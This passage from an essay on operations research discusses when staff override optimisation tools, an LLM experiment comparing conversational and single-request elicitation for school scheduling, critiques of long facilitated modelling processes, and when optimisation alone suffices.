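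Warehouse workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, departed from the computer's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, distinguish two causes. Workers sometimes had better information than the algorithm, and sometimes found the instructions too complicated to carry out exactly, so they used a larger box. The original algorithm used box space well but did not account enough for the people doing the packing. The researchers predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised test, this reduced the average packing time for those packages by 4.5%.

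Other overrides come from mistakes or habit. At a European supermarket chain, staff normally ordered less than the system proposed in about 15% of cases, but in 21% when a product had recently run out. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* attributes this partly to staff mistaking the low sales from an empty shelf for low demand. Their smaller orders made the product more likely to run out again.

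An optimised answer can also fail because people ignore it. In a 2008 pilot at the fashion chain Zara, a pricing tool for clearance sales raised revenue by almost 6%. When Zara introduced it widely in 2010, managers often kept to their old rule of watching how fast stock was selling. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes two changes to the tool's screen that left the optimisation the same. Showing managers the revenue measure the tool was maximising had no significant effect by itself. After the company added a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret, the rate at which franchise managers followed the advice rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%.

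These studies suggest that a company should find out why its staff disagree with the computer, then correct the model, explain it better or block the staff's change. Zalando could identify many of the harmful changes in advance with forecasts it already had. The studies do not support a general rule for or against human judgement.

### A conversation or a single request

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) directly compares a longer and a shorter process in an experiment with language models. The experiment used a small version of San Francisco's school problem, with ten schools and three possible start times, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules.

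The researchers created 436 simulated decision makers, each a language model playing a role such as a parent or a school principal. Each decision maker had a hidden score for schedules, based on one school's start time, the largest number of pupils starting at once, and the average change from the present times. A second language model, with access to an optimisation program, had to find a schedule that scored highest for that decision maker. It could not see the score and had to rely on remarks such as "mornings are hard for our families".

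| Procedure | Simulated decision makers who got a best schedule |
|---|---|
| **Default schedule, before any request** | 8.3% |
| **One request and one reply** | 16.7% |
| **One request, with instructions to share everything** | 26.3% |
| **Conversation of up to 20 turns** | 65.1% |

The conversation clearly did better than a single reply, but part of its advantage may come from having more attempts. The researchers scored each conversation by the best schedule that appeared at any point, and the simulated person had a tool that showed when a schedule could not be improved. A single reply succeeded about one time in six. The optimisation program ran about six times per conversation, and six independent attempts with that chance of success would succeed at least once in 1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 67% of cases.

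Real attempts are not independent, and other results suggest the information exchanged also mattered. When the simulated people spoke vaguely and learned only whether a schedule was the best possible, 44.0% succeeded, after an average of 8.5 turns. When they spoke precisely and learned which of their goals a schedule met, 76.1% succeeded, after an average of 5.3 turns. Ge and colleagues point out that this kind of test does not isolate how well a system discovers missing requirements.

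The system's design also mattered. The system that reached 65.1% had instructions about the school problem and a few reliable tools for changing the optimisation model. A general chatbot that wrote its own code reached 31.4%, and often tried schedules one by one without formulating an optimisation problem. A system with instructions but no such tools once offered to leave some schools without a start time, and the simulated principal agreed, unaware that this broke the optimisation model. Most of these experiments used GPT-4.1, from 2025. With GPT-5, the general chatbot improved to 44.7% while the specialised system stayed at about 63%, so newer language models may need less of this support.

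The experiment supports the view that even clear speakers seldom explain everything they want in one message. It is much weaker evidence for the constructive approach, because the simulated people had fixed scores from the start and could not form preferences during the conversation. Each conversation also served only one person, so no parent had to reach an agreement with a transport coordinator.

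### The case against the longer process

The most obvious objections to the longer process are its cost and delay. Suppose workshops about the clinics would cost €50,000 and postpone the opening by four months, and each month of service is worth €20,000 to residents. The total cost is €130,000. If uncovering a serious mistake would save €400,000, the workshops pay for themselves only if they have at least a 32.5% chance of uncovering one. The Italian team that chose mapping software complained that its evaluation had been too slow, and by the same reasoning the team could have been right even though the work was good.

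Defenders reply that the analyst should fit the effort to the decision, as Phillips does with "requisite" models, and that a telephone call is sometimes enough. They can add that a plan nobody adopts also costs money. These are good reasons to start with a short round of questions, but they do not settle when to stop, because the client rarely knows how likely a serious mistake is.

Critics also object that results depend on the facilitator, who needs the skill to draw out quiet members of a group and keep the loudest person from dictating the model. If only a few experts can make a method work, their successes are weak evidence of what an ordinary client can expect. Group model builders have responded by writing down their routines, as Andersen and Richardson did in *Scripts for Group Model Building* (1997). Scripts can set out what to ask and how long to allow, but facilitators still need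 the judgement to notice that someone has stopped talking. Evaluators should therefore compare several facilitators using the same script.

Hämäläinen and Lahtinen (2016) warn in *Path dependence in Operational Research* that the order of the steps in a modelling project can influence its result, through people's biases, their motives, what they learn along the way and the procedure itself. A longer process has more steps at which this can happen.

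The two researchers demonstrated the effect in experiments with "even swaps", a method in which the client changes two attributes of a plan so that it stays equally attractive. After enough swaps, the plans differ on only one attribute and the better one is obvious. Suppose plan P has a 20-minute journey and costs €2.2 million, while plan Q has a 30-minute journey and costs €2.1 million. If the client values ten minutes at €100,000, the plans are equally good. But people usually demand more to accept a loss than they would pay for the same gain.

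Either plan can win, depending on which one the analyst adjusts. If the analyst asks what saving would make up for lengthening P's journey to 30 minutes, the client may demand €120,000. P then costs €2.08 million and beats Q. If the analyst instead asks how much more the client would pay to shorten Q's journey to 20 minutes, the answer may be €80,000. Q then costs €2.18 million and beats P.

Hämäläinen and Lahtinen want analysts to notice the path, try another one where the result may depend on it, and arrange the questions so that biases cancel out. They do not conclude that analysts should avoid long processes. Here the analyst could ask both questions and tell the client that the plans are too close to separate. An analyst who optimises at once also follows a path, starting with the first objective the client happened to mention, and has less chance to discover how that path affects the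 result. But trying a second path takes time, which makes the objection about cost harder to answer.

The most damaging criticism is that no process can fail the test "the client was satisfied". The process counts as a success if the client liked the plan, or disliked it but learned something. If the client learned nothing, the analyst can say that the process was not finished. People who have given three days to a workshop also have a motive to believe that it was worthwhile.

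Supporters of the constructive approach answer that the client may have had no preference before the process against which to check the result. The best available standard is then whether the client still accepts the reasoning after hearing serious objections. Meinard and Tsoukiàs make this standard stricter by requiring the analyst to look for counterarguments from outsiders. A client can fail that test, but only if somebody other than the analyst decides whether the search was thorough.

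Analysts can also say in advance what would count as failure. Before the first workshop, the health office could write down that the process will have failed if the council has not adopted a plan within a year, if an important group raises an objection that is not in the records, or if the clinics attract less than half the expected visits. Good work could still lead to a bad result by chance, but over twenty projects such records would be more informative than clients' satisfaction. The trials with patients show that researchers can measure what people understand and whether their choices match their values without asking whether they enjoyed the help.

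### When optimisation alone is enough

The evidence gives the longer process its best support where people do not yet know the options or have not said what they want. An organisation can do without it when five conditions hold:

- *One owner*: the same person or body makes the decision, pays for it and bears most of the consequences.
- *An agreed objective*: nobody disputes what the program should maximise or how to weigh one aim against another.
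- *Good data*: the inputs come from measurements or long records of similar cases.
- *Frequent repetition*: the results of many earlier decisions show whether the model works.
- *Cheap correction*: the owner can reverse a bad decision before it does much harm.

The last two conditions can partly make up for weaknesses in the others. A company that repeats a decision every day can discover a forgotten cost if somebody looks for its effects, whereas a city has to discover it by asking people.

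Ordering stock for a warehouse usually meets all five. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, owns the goods and pays for both storage and lost sales. It records sales and stock every day, and can correct a poor order with the next one. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day test of an automated ordering model there in September 2025. The test compared products under the model with similar products in the same categories. By October the model was managing 331 products, with lower costs and less time in stock. The matching was not random, so other differences between the products may have contributed, but the company can keep comparing and switch the model off if the advantage disappears. It does not need a workshop before each order, although somebody first had to decide how much an empty shelf matters. The supermarket managers who moved their orders to quiet days show that such a decision can need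 revision.

The decision about the city's clinics meets none of the conditions. The health office proposes the sites, the council pays and the residents live with the result. Councillors disagree about whether crowded districts should come first, and the number of future patients is a forecast. The city will not make a similar choice for many years, and a clinic in the wrong district would cost about a million euros to replace. An exact program can still find the cheapest plan that serves everyone, but the office should talk to the council and the residents before running it.
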